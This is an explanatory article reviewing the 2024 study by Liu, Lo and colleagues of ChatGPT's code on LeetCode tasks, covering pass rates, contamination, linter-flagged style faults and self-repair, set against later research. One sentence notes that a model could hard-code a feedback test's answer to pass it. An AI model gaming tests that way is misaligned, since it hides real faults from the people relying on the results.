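# David Lo and co-authors on the quality and reliability of ChatGPT-generated code

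## The study and how the code was produced

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce more. Some of that text was source code, so ChatGPT can write a computer program from a description in plain English. In 2023, seven software engineering researchers studied the quality of such programs. They had ChatGPT write 4,066 programs for 2,033 programming exercises, tested each program, checked it for poor style, and asked ChatGPT to repair the faults. Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code* that about two thirds of the programs passed every test and nearly half had problems with style or maintainability.

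### Authors and dates

David Lo, listed last on the 2024 study, is OUB Chair Professor of Computer Science at Singapore Management University and co-directs its research centre for intelligent software engineering. The first author is Yue Liu of Monash University in Australia. The other five are Thanh Le-Cong, Ratnadira Widyasari, Chakkrit Tantithamthavorn, Li Li and Xuan-Bach D. Le, who worked at universities in Australia, Singapore and China. In this field the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, and the last is often a senior adviser. Liu and colleagues say that the first three authors sorted the faults into categories, but they credit no result to any one person, so calling the findings Lo's is shorthand for joint work.

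The group posted *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code* online on 24 July 2023 and revised it on 15 December. The revision changed a few counts by one to three programs, but nothing of substance. The journal ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology (TOSEM) published the paper in June 2024, and the authors presented it a year later at FSE 2025, a software engineering conference in Trondheim.

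### Why they asked

Programmers already had AI tools for writing code, such as GitHub's Copilot, but those were products for professionals. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Liu and colleagues pointed out that these included novice programmers and people who had never written code. Such a person can ask for a program and receive one that looks plausible, but cannot tell what is wrong with it. The authors feared that bugs and security holes would slip into users' projects, and that if enough people worked this way, the quality of software in general would fall.

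They did not test that fear directly. The study had no human participants, so its results show how often faults occurred but not how often users missed them. They also called their paper the first formal study of the reliability and quality of ChatGPT's code, which seems too strong because their own reference list includes a May 2023 evaluation titled *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* Later in the paper they claim more narrowly that nobody before them had evaluated ChatGPT's code with attention to when each task appeared, which is easier to accept.

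Their research questions were these:

1. How effective is ChatGPT at writing code for programming tasks?
2. What problems are common in the code it writes?
3. Can ChatGPT fix those problems when a user prompts it to?

### Tasks, prompt and model

The exercises came from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Each problem has a written description with examples, a difficulty label, and a template that fixes the function's name and the form of its input and output. The site runs each solution against its own tests. In March 2023 it had 2,617 problems. Liu and colleagues kept those designed for Java and Python and dropped those open only to paying subscribers. That left 2,033, of which 501 were easy, 1,064 medium and 468 hard.

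Lo and his co-authors did not use the standard test sets of the time, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (974 tasks), because both were already old and lacked detailed dates for their tasks. Such tasks, or their solutions, may have been in a model's training data. This overlap, called contamination, inflates the score because the model can reproduce memorized answers. LeetCode problems can be sorted by date, so the researchers could compare tasks from before the training cutoff (the date after which nothing entered the model's training data) with tasks from after it. Most of the 2,033 LeetCode problems date from before 2021, but more than 400 are newer.

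ChatGPT wrote one Python program and one Java program for each task. The prompt began "Please provide a code implementation of the following description", followed by the problem text. A second instruction was to write valid code in the chosen language using LeetCode's template. The prompt was "zero-shot", meaning it contained no sample solutions. The authors did not ask for tidy or readable code, so the style faults in the study show what ChatGPT did by default, and a user who asked for clean code might have seen fewer. They used the same wording throughout and conceded that the choice of prompt can heavily affect the result.

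The authors used the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, from the GPT-3.5 series, with training data up to 2021. They wrote a script that logs in to LeetCode, submits programs and collects the verdicts, according to ecosyste.ms' *ChatGPT-CodeGen-Analysis* (2023), a copy of the notes to their published code and data.

They used the verdicts to calculate pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's first program passes every test. If ChatGPT's first program passes for seven of ten tasks, pass@1 is 0.70. A program that fails a single test counts as a failure, but one that passes them all can still contain a bug that none of them triggers. Liu and colleagues considered this risk minimal, reasoning that LeetCode designs its tests carefully. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), who also used LeetCode in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, warned that its tests are not exhaustive.

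### One run per task

A language model picks each next piece of text with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely next piece. Liu and colleagues ran ChatGPT once per task with the temperature set to 0. They wrote that this setting made it "deterministic", meaning that the same prompt would always produce the same program.

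ChatGPT can produce different code for the same task even at temperature 0. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent each of 829 programming tasks to ChatGPT's models five times and compared what the resulting programs did. At temperature 0, 18% of the tasks in HumanEval and 44% in CodeContests, a set of competition problems, had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. At the default temperature of 1, the shares were 48% and 76%. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (2023), another study of ChatGPT's code, also recommends temperature 0, but only as a way to reduce the variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, attribute the remaining variation to the systems that run the models, including limits on numerical precision and the way servers group requests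 into batches. A tiny numerical difference can change which word the model picks, and the text after that word then changes too.

How much does this matter for the 2024 study? For the overall pass rates, rather little. Zhou and colleagues give a formula that makes the size of the problem clear. Suppose that on any one attempt the model has a probability p of solving a given task, with a different p for each task. If the set of tasks is fixed, the chance element in the score has variance

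μ / (N × R)

where N is the number of tasks, R is the number of runs per task, and μ is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. The quantity p(1 − p) is zero for a task that the model always solves or always fails, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the odds are even. With 2,033 tasks and one run, then, the standard deviation of the pass rate in either language is at most about 1.1 percentage points. For the 468 hard tasks alone it is at most about 2.3.

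The real figures are probably lower. When Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent LeetCode problems, about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. But Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on 500 software repair tasks and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst runs, with no less variation at temperature 0. Agents work through many steps, though, so small differences can grow more than they would in a single short program. Even so, a gap of two or three points between small groups of tasks in the 2024 study deserves little weight.

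Running each task once mainly limits what the 2024 study can show about individual tasks. If ChatGPT would solve a problem six times in ten, one run records either a pass or a failure, just as it would for a problem the model always solves or always fails. The study's failures therefore mix tasks that were beyond the model with tasks it would have solved on another attempt, and nobody can separate them afterwards. The same applies to style, since a program with a clumsy loop might have been clean on another run. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that one run gives no estimate of μ, and they suggest that two or three runs are enough to get one.

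The single run still has some merit. Ouyang and colleagues observe that developers are unlikely to keep asking until they get a correct program, so the first answer matters most in practice. They also found similar average test results at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests that the unusual temperature setting did not distort the pass rates much.

### Faults that tests do not catch

A program can give the right answer and still be badly written. To check for this, Liu and colleagues used static analysis tools, which compare source code with a list of rules without running it and print a warning wherever the code breaks one. They ran Pylint and Flake8 on the Python programs, and PMD and Checkstyle on the Java ones. To keep trivial warnings out of the count, they ignored those about blank space, line breaks and naming conventions.

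Much of what such tools find is called code smells, features that do not break the program but may make it harder to read or change. The authors' first example is a ten-line Python function that searches a list for a target value and returns the distance from a starting position to the nearest match. (They label it as a solution to a problem about frequencies, which looks like a slip, since the code measures distance.) The function also stores the position of that match in a variable called `min_index` but never uses it. The result is correct, but a programmer who later has to change the function must work out whether `min_index` matters. The study files faults that cause this kind of extra work under "code style and maintainability". They vary a good deal in seriousness, and the authors themselves say that an unused variable in ten lines is minor.

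### The opening example

The authors begin with LeetCode problem 1093 to show how ChatGPT's code can mislead. The input is a list called `count`, in which the entry at position k is the number of times the value k occurs in a large sample. In the example, the list is 0, 1, 3, 4 followed by zeros, so the sample contains one 1, three 2s and four 3s. These eight items add up to 1 + 6 + 12 = 19, and their mean is 19/8 = 2.375.

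ChatGPT's program correctly adds up the counts to get 8, then multiplies each value by its count and adds the results to get 19. It divides 19 by 8 in the line `mean = countSum / totalNum`, but returns 2 instead of 2.375. Liu and colleagues explain that the division rounds down to an integer because both numbers are integers, and they remark that a person unfamiliar with Python could easily miss this.

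The explanation is true only of Python 2. Zadka and van Rossum (2001), in *PEP 238*, proposed changing the division rule because it so easily produced wrong results, and in Python 3 the same line gives 2.375. According to LeetCode's *What are the environments for the programming languages*, the option "Python" means version 2.7, which is no longer maintained, and "Python3" is a separate option. This program returned 2, so it ran under Python 2. It may not be typical of the study, because other Python programs in the paper use a notation that Python 2 does not accept, and the sample submission in the authors' notes selects "Python3".

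The program failed because it returned a single number where LeetCode's checker required a list, not because of rounding. The error message in the authors' figure reads "2 is not valid value for the expected return type double[]", where `double[]` means a list of decimal numbers. With the division corrected, the program would have returned 2.375 and failed in the same way. The full problem, LeetCode's *Statistics from a Large Sample*, requires five statistics (minimum, maximum, mean, median and mode), and the correct output for this input is the list 1, 3, 2.375, 2.5, 3.

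It is hard to say how much ChatGPT is to blame. The figure shows a prompt for the mean alone, but the template beneath it specifies a list. If ChatGPT received that prompt, its instructions conflicted, and it followed the description. If it received the full problem, it left out four of the five statistics. In the July 2023 version, Liu and colleagues called the program "a simplified version" of what ChatGPT had written, so the original may have been different. In any case, their diagnosis is incomplete, because the fault they found was real but the program would still have failed all 52 of LeetCode's tests with it fixed.

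## How often the code worked and how well it was written

About two thirds of ChatGPT's programs passed every test, but the result depended heavily on the task. On easy tasks the first program worked almost nine times in ten, while on hard ones it failed more often than not. Liu and colleagues report these pass@1 rates:

| Difficulty | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.890 | 0.860 |
| Medium | 0.674 | 0.710 |
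| Hard | 0.400 | 0.468 |
| All tasks | 0.664 | 0.691 |

Longer programs also failed more often. In Python, pass@1 fell from 0.872 for programs under 10 lines to 0.265 for those over 50. In Java, it fell from 0.838 for programs of 10 to 20 lines to 0.478 for those over 50. Lo and his co-authors suggest that more code means more interactions between its parts, and so more room for error. Task difficulty may also explain the drop, since hard tasks usually need longer programs and they did not compare short and long programs of the same difficulty.

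Lo and his co-authors list programming language among the factors that "significantly and substantially" affect performance, which contradicts their own test. They compared Python and Java with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. The p-value was 0.471 overall and at least 0.34 at every difficulty level, while researchers usually require less than 0.05 to call a difference significant. Those p-values look too high, though. An ordinary comparison of two proportions, applied to the published rates, gives about 0.07 overall and 0.04 for hard tasks. Java may therefore have had a small advantage on hard tasks, but one result near 0.04 among four comparisons is weak evidence, and Python was ahead on easy tasks.

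### Older and newer tasks

A task's publication date mattered far more than the programming language. ChatGPT solved more than half of the hard tasks LeetCode published before June 2021, but only about one in ten of the later ones. The drop was much smaller for easy tasks. Across all difficulty levels, the tasks ChatGPT passed were clearly older than the ones it failed. Cliff's delta, which ranges in size from 0 (no difference between two groups) to 1 (no overlap), was 0.511 for Python and 0.446 for Java.

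Liu and colleagues suggest contamination as the cause, since the model's training data ended in September 2021. But the newer tasks may have been harder.

Splitting the results by difficulty helps to separate these explanations. If LeetCode had only started to publish a larger share of hard tasks, the overall pass rate would have fallen but the rate for hard tasks would not. It did fall, so a change in the mix cannot be the whole story. The split does not settle the matter, however, because LeetCode has only three difficulty labels, and a "hard" task from 2022 may be harder than one from 2016. The timing is also slightly off for contamination, since the fall began with tasks from about three months before the cutoff. (People may need a few months to post solutions online, which would explain the gap.)

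Better evidence comes from models with different training cutoffs. In *LiveCodeBench* (2024), a benchmark of dated contest problems, a DeepSeek model's scores dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023. GPT-4o's scores dropped on problems from November 2023 onwards, its official cutoff. If LeetCode problems had just become harder, both models' scores should have dropped at the same time. Scores on problems from AtCoder, another contest site, stayed roughly level.

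Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on problems from the contest site Codeforces, which gives each problem a numerical difficulty score. They counted how often each problem's name appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, as a rough measure of how often the problem appeared in the model's training data. Among equally difficult problems from before the training cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of that count was associated with 2.5% higher odds of passing a test. For problems from after the cutoff, the figure was 1.4%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.081). The error ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the difference is only suggestive for GPT-3.5. It was much clearer for GPT-4, at 4.5% before the cutoff and zero after. Roberts and colleagues add that they cannot rule out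 a hidden factor that affected both exposure and performance.

*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compares programming languages. GPT-4o's pass rate in Java fell from 52.0% on tasks from before its training cutoff to 32.8% on later tasks, but stayed level in OCaml and Haskell, which are rare in training data. If the later tasks were harder, scores should have fallen in every language, though the OCaml and Haskell scores were already low and had less room to fall.

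There is also evidence that newer LeetCode tasks are harder. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) tested how well models wrote test cases for LeetCode programs. OpenAI's o3-mini did worse on programs from after its October 2023 cutoff, but so did three models with later cutoffs, which could have seen all the programs in training. The newer programs were more complex, averaging 289 statements per path through the code, compared with 220 for the older ones. However, o3-mini's accuracy on the newer programs was still 89% of its accuracy on the older ones, whereas ChatGPT kept only about a fifth of its pass rate on hard tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that scores on coding tasks do not always fall after a cutoff and sometimes rise.

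Contamination therefore probably explains much of the fall, and harder tasks some of the rest, but the data do not show how much each contributed. Giving the same 2,033 tasks to a model with a later cutoff would help separate the two. If that model also did badly on tasks from mid-2021 onwards, the cause would be the difficulty of the tasks. Either way, the average of two thirds comes mostly from old tasks and overstates how well ChatGPT would have done on a new problem, especially a hard one.

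### How the programs failed

Of the 4,066 programs, 2,756 passed every test. Another 1,082 ran but gave wrong outputs, 177 failed to compile or crashed, and 51 were too slow. Wrong outputs made up 83% of the failures and are the hardest for a novice to notice because, unlike crashes, they produce no error message.

The most common cause of a crash was reading past the end of a list, which accounted for 45 of the Java errors and 25 of the Python ones. Using the wrong type of data, such as text in place of a number, was more common in Python (27 cases) than in Java (6). The authors suggest this is because Python does not require programmers to declare types. In their text they count 80 Python and 97 Java programs that crashed, but two of their tables give 90 and 87.

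Their example of a wrong output comes from LeetCode problem 746, where the task is to find the cheapest way past the last step of a staircase. Each step has a cost, and the climber may start on either of the first two steps. After paying for a step, the climber may go up one or two. With costs of 10, 15 and 20, the answer is 15, because the climber can start on the second step, pay 15 and climb two.

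ChatGPT's program builds a table called `dp` of the cheapest totals so far. It fills the first two entries with the first two costs, and works out each later entry with this rule:

`dp[i] = min(dp[i-1], dp[i-2]) + cost[i-1]`

Python counts from zero, so `cost[0]` is 10, `cost[1]` is 15 and `cost[2]` is 20. The table fills up like this:

| Entry | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| `dp[0]` | `cost[0]` | 10 |
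| `dp[1]` | `cost[1]` | 15 |
| `dp[2]` | min(15, 10) + 15 | 25 |
| `dp[3]` | min(25, 15) + 20 | 35 |

The program returns the smaller of the last two entries, which is 25.

The error is that the first two entries and the rule number the steps differently. In the first two entries, `dp[i]` includes the cost of step i, but in the rule it includes the cost of step i − 1. The 15 therefore enters the table twice, in `dp[1]` and again in `dp[2]`. Setting `dp[0]` to 0 and `dp[1]` to `cost[0]` corrects the program by making the starting values match the rule. The table then reads 0, 10, 15, 30, and the smaller of the last two entries is 15.

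Liu and colleagues explain this eight-line example wrongly. They say the climber reaches 15 by using the steps that cost 10 and 20, but those add up to 30. They also say that the loop runs once too often and so includes the last step's cost, but the wrong answer of 25 is 10 + 15, which leaves that cost out. If a programmer took their advice, stopped the loop one step earlier and returned the last two entries it had filled, the program would give 15 here only by luck. With costs of 1, 100 and 1, it would return 100, when the right answer is 2.

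### Sorting the faults

Lo and his co-authors used four static analysis tools, or linters. Pylint checks Python code against coding standards and reports likely mistakes. Flake8 combines three smaller Python tools that check syntax, style and complexity. For Java, PMD flags code that is likely to cause problems, and Checkstyle checks code against a set of conventions.

The first three authors then sorted the faults by hand. They drew a random sample of 154 tasks and made a card for each, with the task's title, ChatGPT's code, the test results and the linter warnings. They grouped the cards by discussion and named the groups afterwards, a method called open card sorting. This gave four categories:

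- compilation and runtime errors
- wrong outputs
- code style and maintainability
- performance and efficiency

They derived rules from these groups and applied them to all 4,066 programs. A sample of 154 is enough to find the common kinds of fault, but it could miss some rare ones. A fault that affected 1% of tasks had about a one in five chance of not appearing in the sample.

By these rules, 1,930 programs (47%) had maintainability issues, including 39% of the Python programs and 56% of the Java ones. Of the 2,756 programs that passed every test, 1,243 had maintainability issues, which leaves 1,513 (37% of all programs) that passed and had none. The authors do not give this figure, but they report that 2,553 programs had a quality issue of some kind, which leaves the same 1,513. The share works out to about 42% for Python and 32% for Java.

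The linters flagged 45% of the programs that passed the tests and 52% of those that failed, so passing was only loosely related to clean code. In Java, the share of programs with warnings rose steadily with difficulty, from 46% for easy tasks to 67% for hard ones. This is partly because harder tasks tend to need longer programs, which have more lines that can break a rule.

### How much the warnings matter

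Many of the warnings concern conventions. These were the commonest:

| Language | Warning | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Loop counts positions where the built-in `enumerate` would be neater | 213 |
| Python | Unnecessary `else` after a `return` | 161 |
| Python | Unused variable | 103 |
| Java | Several variables declared in one statement | 334 |
| Java | New value assigned to a parameter | 176 |
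| Java | Loop could take a simpler form | 114 |
| Java | Redundant modifier (a keyword with no effect) | 112 |

Most of these slow a reader down by a few seconds at worst, and some warnings make little sense for exercises of this kind. In 54 Java programs, the linter recommended a data structure designed for programs with several threads (parts that run at the same time), but most LeetCode solutions have only one. The authors said they had left out warnings about blank space and naming, but their lists of the ten most common warnings still include missing blank lines, in 28 Python programs, and ambiguous variable names, in 38.

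One of their examples shows how a linter warning can be misleading. In LeetCode problem 1297, the task is to find how often the most common substring occurs, given limits on its length and on the number of different letters in it. The linter flagged ChatGPT's function for never using `maxSize`, the upper limit on length. But LeetCode's template requires that parameter, and a good solution does not need it. ChatGPT's program checked only substrings of the shortest allowed length, which is enough because any longer substring contains one of that length that occurs at least as often and has no more different letters.

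Other warnings deserve more attention. In 63 Python programs, ChatGPT reused the name of a built-in function. For example, a program that stores a number under the name `sum` will crash if it later tries to add up a list with `sum`. The linters also flagged 36 Python programs for having too many branches and 81 Java programs for having too many possible paths through a method. Such code is harder to test and change.

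Liu and colleagues also say that the four most common Java warnings account for "more than 36%" of the Java programs. They added the number of programs with each warning (334, 176, 114 and 112) and divided by the total of 2,033, so a program with two of the warnings counts twice. The true share could be anywhere from 16%, if the other three warnings all fell on the same 334 programs, to 36%, if no program had more than one of the four.

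The larger gap is that the study has no human-written code for comparison, so nobody can tell whether 47% is high. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, provide a comparison on other tasks. They took 787,562 human-written functions from open-source projects and had AI models write new versions from the functions' descriptions. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which wrote Python and Java versions.

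Improta and colleagues found different kinds of faults in human-written and AI-generated code. The human-written functions tended to have problems typical of mature projects that have changed over time, while the AI code had more simple, repetitive ones, such as unused parameters. GPT-3.5's Python functions were about half as long as the human ones, at 6.8 lines against 12.8. They think this is because AI models leave out things like handling for errors and unusual cases. If so, a short function may draw few warnings because it does less than it should.

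Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed research on the quality of AI-written code and judged linter results easy to obtain and repeatable but "weakly valid". In one case from the review, output that was effectively empty had no code smells and a perfect maintainability score. Results also depend on the tool. In the 2024 study, only one of the ten most common Python warnings came from both Pylint and Flake8, and none of the ten most common Java warnings came from both PMD and Checkstyle. The figure of 1,930 is best read as a count of programs that broke at least one rule in a particular set, since it mixes trivial faults with a smaller number of real ones.

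### One-shot code in 2026

AI models have improved greatly since the 2024 study. By September 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, had reached 97%. The models work on these problems as agents that can take many steps, so the score doesn't measure one-shot code. It may also be inflated. According to Kadam, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February because it was "increasingly contaminated". Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI also audited a group of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct answers.

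Kadam tested thirteen current models on problems from Codeforces contests held after 1 July 2026, so that no model could have seen them in training, and counted only each model's first program for each problem. The three closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, solved 67% to 70%. The leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, solved 41% to 62%. The best of these rates are close to ChatGPT's average in the 2024 study, but they come from unseen contest problems.

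The models that solved more problems also wrote cleaner and safer code. Across the thirteen models, pass rate had a correlation of −0.96 with maintainability issues per thousand lines and −0.97 with security issues. Their code was hardly faster, however, with correlations of only 0.22 and 0.15 between pass rate and two measures of efficiency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 70% of the contest problems and OpenAI's older gpt-oss-120b only 22%, yet gpt-oss-120b scored slightly higher on the first efficiency measure (79.4 against 78.1).

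Linters still find many issues in the new models' code. On a set of security-related Python tasks, 87% of Claude Opus 5.5's one-shot programs had at least one maintainability issue, about the same as gpt-oss-120b's 86%. But on two other sets of tasks, Opus had 21 issues per thousand lines and gpt-oss-120b had 29. The 2024 study reports how many programs had at least one warning, a measure that can therefore miss differences in quality.

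Security is a more serious weakness. In BaxBench, one of Kadam's tests, models write the server side of a web application, and the test then runs attacks against it. The best of the thirteen models produced a program that worked and withstood every attack only 59% of the time.

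## Whether ChatGPT could repair its own code

ChatGPT fixed some of the faults in its code when Liu and colleagues pointed them out, but it left many in place and added new ones. The researchers ran two experiments, the first with a single round of feedback and the second with up to four rounds on newer tasks.

### One round of feedback

The researchers wrote two kinds of repair prompt. In simple feedback, they told ChatGPT only that "The generated code has quality issues" and asked for "a better code implementation as expected by the task description". In detailed feedback, they made the same request but also listed the issues, using the linters' warnings and the error messages from running the program.

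They measured success with a fix rate:

fix rate = issues that no longer occur / all issues

ChatGPT fixed roughly 20% to 60% of the issues, depending on the language, the kind of fault and the prompt. Detailed feedback worked better for style and maintainability issues in both languages, and with it ChatGPT fixed more than 60% of those issues in Python. Simple feedback worked better for crashes, wrong outputs and slow programs. With simple feedback, ChatGPT also fixed more than 60% of the slow Java programs, but the study had only 51 slow programs across both languages, so that rate is based on a few dozen cases at most.

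Liu and colleagues think the difference comes from how specific the messages were. A linter gives the line and often the fix, as in "This for loop can be replaced by a foreach loop". A slow program produces only the word "TIMEOUT". A wrong output produces a failed assertion, which gives the test's input and expected answer. For the staircase program, ChatGPT received the three costs and the expected answer but not the program's own answer, so it had to work through the code to find the mistake.

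This explains why the details helped less with such faults, but not why they did worse than no details at all. Lo and his co-authors suggest that the extra text confused ChatGPT. Simple feedback may also have worked because it prompted a fresh start, since they noticed that ChatGPT sometimes replied with a completely different program. A program built on the wrong method may need replacing, while one with an unused variable needs only a small edit. The study does not report how much of each program changed, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

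### When a repair breaks the program

Repairs also introduced new issues, more often after simple feedback than after detailed feedback. The paper's example is LeetCode problem 1323, where the task is to make a number consisting of 6s and 9s as large as possible by changing at most one digit. The solution is to change the leftmost 6 to a 9, so 69 becomes 99. ChatGPT's first Java program did this correctly, but the linter flagged a loop that could be written more simply. After detailed feedback, ChatGPT changed the loop and the program still worked. After simple feedback, it wrote a new program that gave wrong answers.

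The new program is meant to change a 6 to a 9 by adding 3 at that digit's position. It searches for a 6 from right to left, but its position counter moves from left to right. With 69, the search reaches the 6 when the counter is at the last digit, so the program adds 3 and returns 72. With 96, it finds the 6 while the counter is still at the first digit, so it adds 30 and returns 126. It gets 9669 right only because the search stops at the second 6 when the counter is at the first.

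Under the fix rate formula, this repair counts as a success if the linter's original warning is gone. Liu and colleagues counted new issues separately, and they don't report how many programs in the single-round experiment ended up better overall.

### Several rounds

The second experiment used 402 LeetCode tasks from 2022 onwards, after ChatGPT's training cutoff. In each round, the researchers gave ChatGPT feedback on its latest version of the program, within the same conversation. They stopped when the program had no issues left or after four rounds.

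The pass rate rose clearly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while the share of programs without maintainability issues kept rising. Java with simple feedback was an exception, with "a small decline in the pass rate" that the authors attribute to the lack of detail in the prompt. The decline may have happened because a program that passed every test still went back to ChatGPT if a linter had flagged it, and simple feedback did not indicate whether the problem was a wrong answer or a redundant keyword. Each extra round could therefore break working code, as in problem 1323.

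Vague requests for improvement can make code worse with later models too. In one study that Kadam reviewed, researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o to improve ten secure C and Java programs, and critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6% after five rounds.

In the first experiment, simple feedback did better than detailed feedback on three of the four categories of issue. Over several rounds, however, detailed feedback produced far more programs with no issues of any kind. Both results can hold because those programs had to be free of style issues as well as errors, and style issues were very common and were the kind that detailed feedback fixed best.

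### What the prompts gave away

Both kinds of feedback require someone to know that the code is faulty. The researchers asked ChatGPT to repair only programs that had already failed a test or drawn a warning, so even simple feedback gave it useful information. A novice could run a linter on any program, but would need tests or a known answer to discover a wrong output. Novices, the users the researchers worried about, are therefore poorly placed to ask ChatGPT to fix wrong outputs, which are the most important faults to repair.

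When an output was wrong, the detailed feedback also included a test from the suite later used to score the repair. A model could pass that test by hard-coding the answer for its input. This would rarely be enough on LeetCode, which usually runs many tests per problem, but it is safer to use separate tests for feedback and scoring.

In *LLMLOOP*, Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write Java programs for 164 tasks, used example tests to guide the repairs, and scored the results on hidden tests. Averaged over ten runs, pass@1 rose from 71.65% to 76.40% once the model had fixed compilation errors, and to 79.51% after feedback from the example tests. So repairs based on failed tests can carry over to tests the model has not seen, although that step added only about three points. Feedback from PMD, one of the linters in the 2024 study, then raised the score only to 79.57%.

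### Repair or a fresh attempt

Each repair uses another call to the model, which the user could instead spend on a new program. Liu and colleagues did not make this comparison. If p is again the model's chance of solving a task on one attempt, the share of failures that a fresh attempt would fix without any feedback is

average of p(1 − p) / average of (1 − p)

Of ChatGPT's Python programs, 66% passed and about 34% failed. If a fresh attempt would turn 5% of all the programs from failing to passing, it would fix about 15% of the failures. The real percentage is unknown, so the fix rates for wrong outputs and crashes include an unknown amount of luck.

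Olausson, Inala and colleagues ran the best early test of this objection in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). They compared repair with fresh attempts, allowing each the same total number of programs. One of their models was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, as in the 2024 study. On 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems, repair improved GPT-3.5's results only marginally, and only when the model began with many different programs. GPT-4's results improved by up to 8%.

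GPT-4's results also depended on how the attempts were divided between writing new programs and repairing them. When it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts. The 2024 study always started from a single program, which leaves little chance of finding a better starting point.

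Olausson and colleagues think self-repair is limited by the model's ability to explain what went wrong. When human programmers explained the bugs in place of GPT-4, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. This fits the 2024 study's finding that a failed assertion alone gave ChatGPT little help.

Newer models are better at repair. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google up to four rounds of error messages. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. As with ChatGPT, most of the gain came in the first two rounds. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of failed assertions.

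Not all of these gains came from fixing bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most on HumanEval, but its initial score was low partly because its reasoning text interfered with the script that extracted its code.

For four of the models, Arimbur also compared repair with fresh attempts on HumanEval:

| Model | First program plus up to four repairs | Five fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
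| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Arimbur concludes that repair helps more as models become more capable. That may be right, but the gaps are only four to six tasks out of 164, and the fresh attempts used a higher temperature.

His claim that repair always uses fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) is less convincing. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer, but it stopped as soon as a program passed, while the comparison always generated five fresh programs per task. By his figures, Llama 3.3 70B used about 475 tokens per call with repair and about 280 per fresh attempt. If the fresh attempts had also stopped at the first success, they would probably have used fewer tokens than repair.

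*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separates the effect of feedback from the effect of another try. It tested three small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. After a failure, the model received the original prompt again, the prompt with its failed program and a notice saying only that the program was incorrect, or a version with diagnostic information. The second condition closely resembles the 2024 study's simple feedback. Plain retries worked better than repair, which agrees with Arimbur's result for his smallest model.

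### Repair with a linter

Linter feedback is probably the easiest kind for a novice to use in repairing code, because a linter needs no tests. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) tried this feedback with GPT-4o on 470 security-related Python tasks. For up to ten rounds, they marked faulty lines with warnings from Pylint and Bandit, a tool that looks for security weaknesses. They scored each version by its warnings, giving security problems the most weight, and gave any program that failed a test the lowest possible score. GPT-4o's new version replaced the old one only if it scored at least as well.

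When GPT-4o worked on two issues per round, the share of programs with security warnings fell from 45% to 13%, and the share with warnings about coding conventions fell from 86% to 18%. The share that passed the tests rose from 37% to 47%. However, the study measured the repairs with the same tools that guided them. The replacement rule also never let a failing program replace a passing one, so the pass rate on those tests could not fall. Blyth and colleagues did not compare the loop with ten fresh attempts.

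One of their examples shows why the tests were necessary. A function counted the rows in a database table by pasting the table's name into a query, and Bandit flagged this because an attacker could use it to insert commands. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, and the authors treat the issue as resolved. But SQLite, the database system in the example, does not accept a placeholder for a table name, so the repaired function would pass Bandit's check without ever returning a count.

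Kadam tested a similar loop against best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes several programs independently and a ranking rule picks one. Both methods could use the same number of calls. The rule first discarded programs that failed the example tests in the prompt, then chose the one with the fewest and least serious linter warnings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5 with four calls per task. The last column gives the smallest difference that Kadam treats as significant:

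| Measure | One program | Best of four | Linter loop | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a maintainability issue | 87% | 75% | 38% | 3.2 points |
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Readability and maintainability score from an AI judge (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 | 0.08 |
| Programs both correct and secure | 75% | 78% | 80% | 5.4 points |
| Contest problems from after 1 July 2026 solved | 70% | 68% | 72% | 5.7 points |

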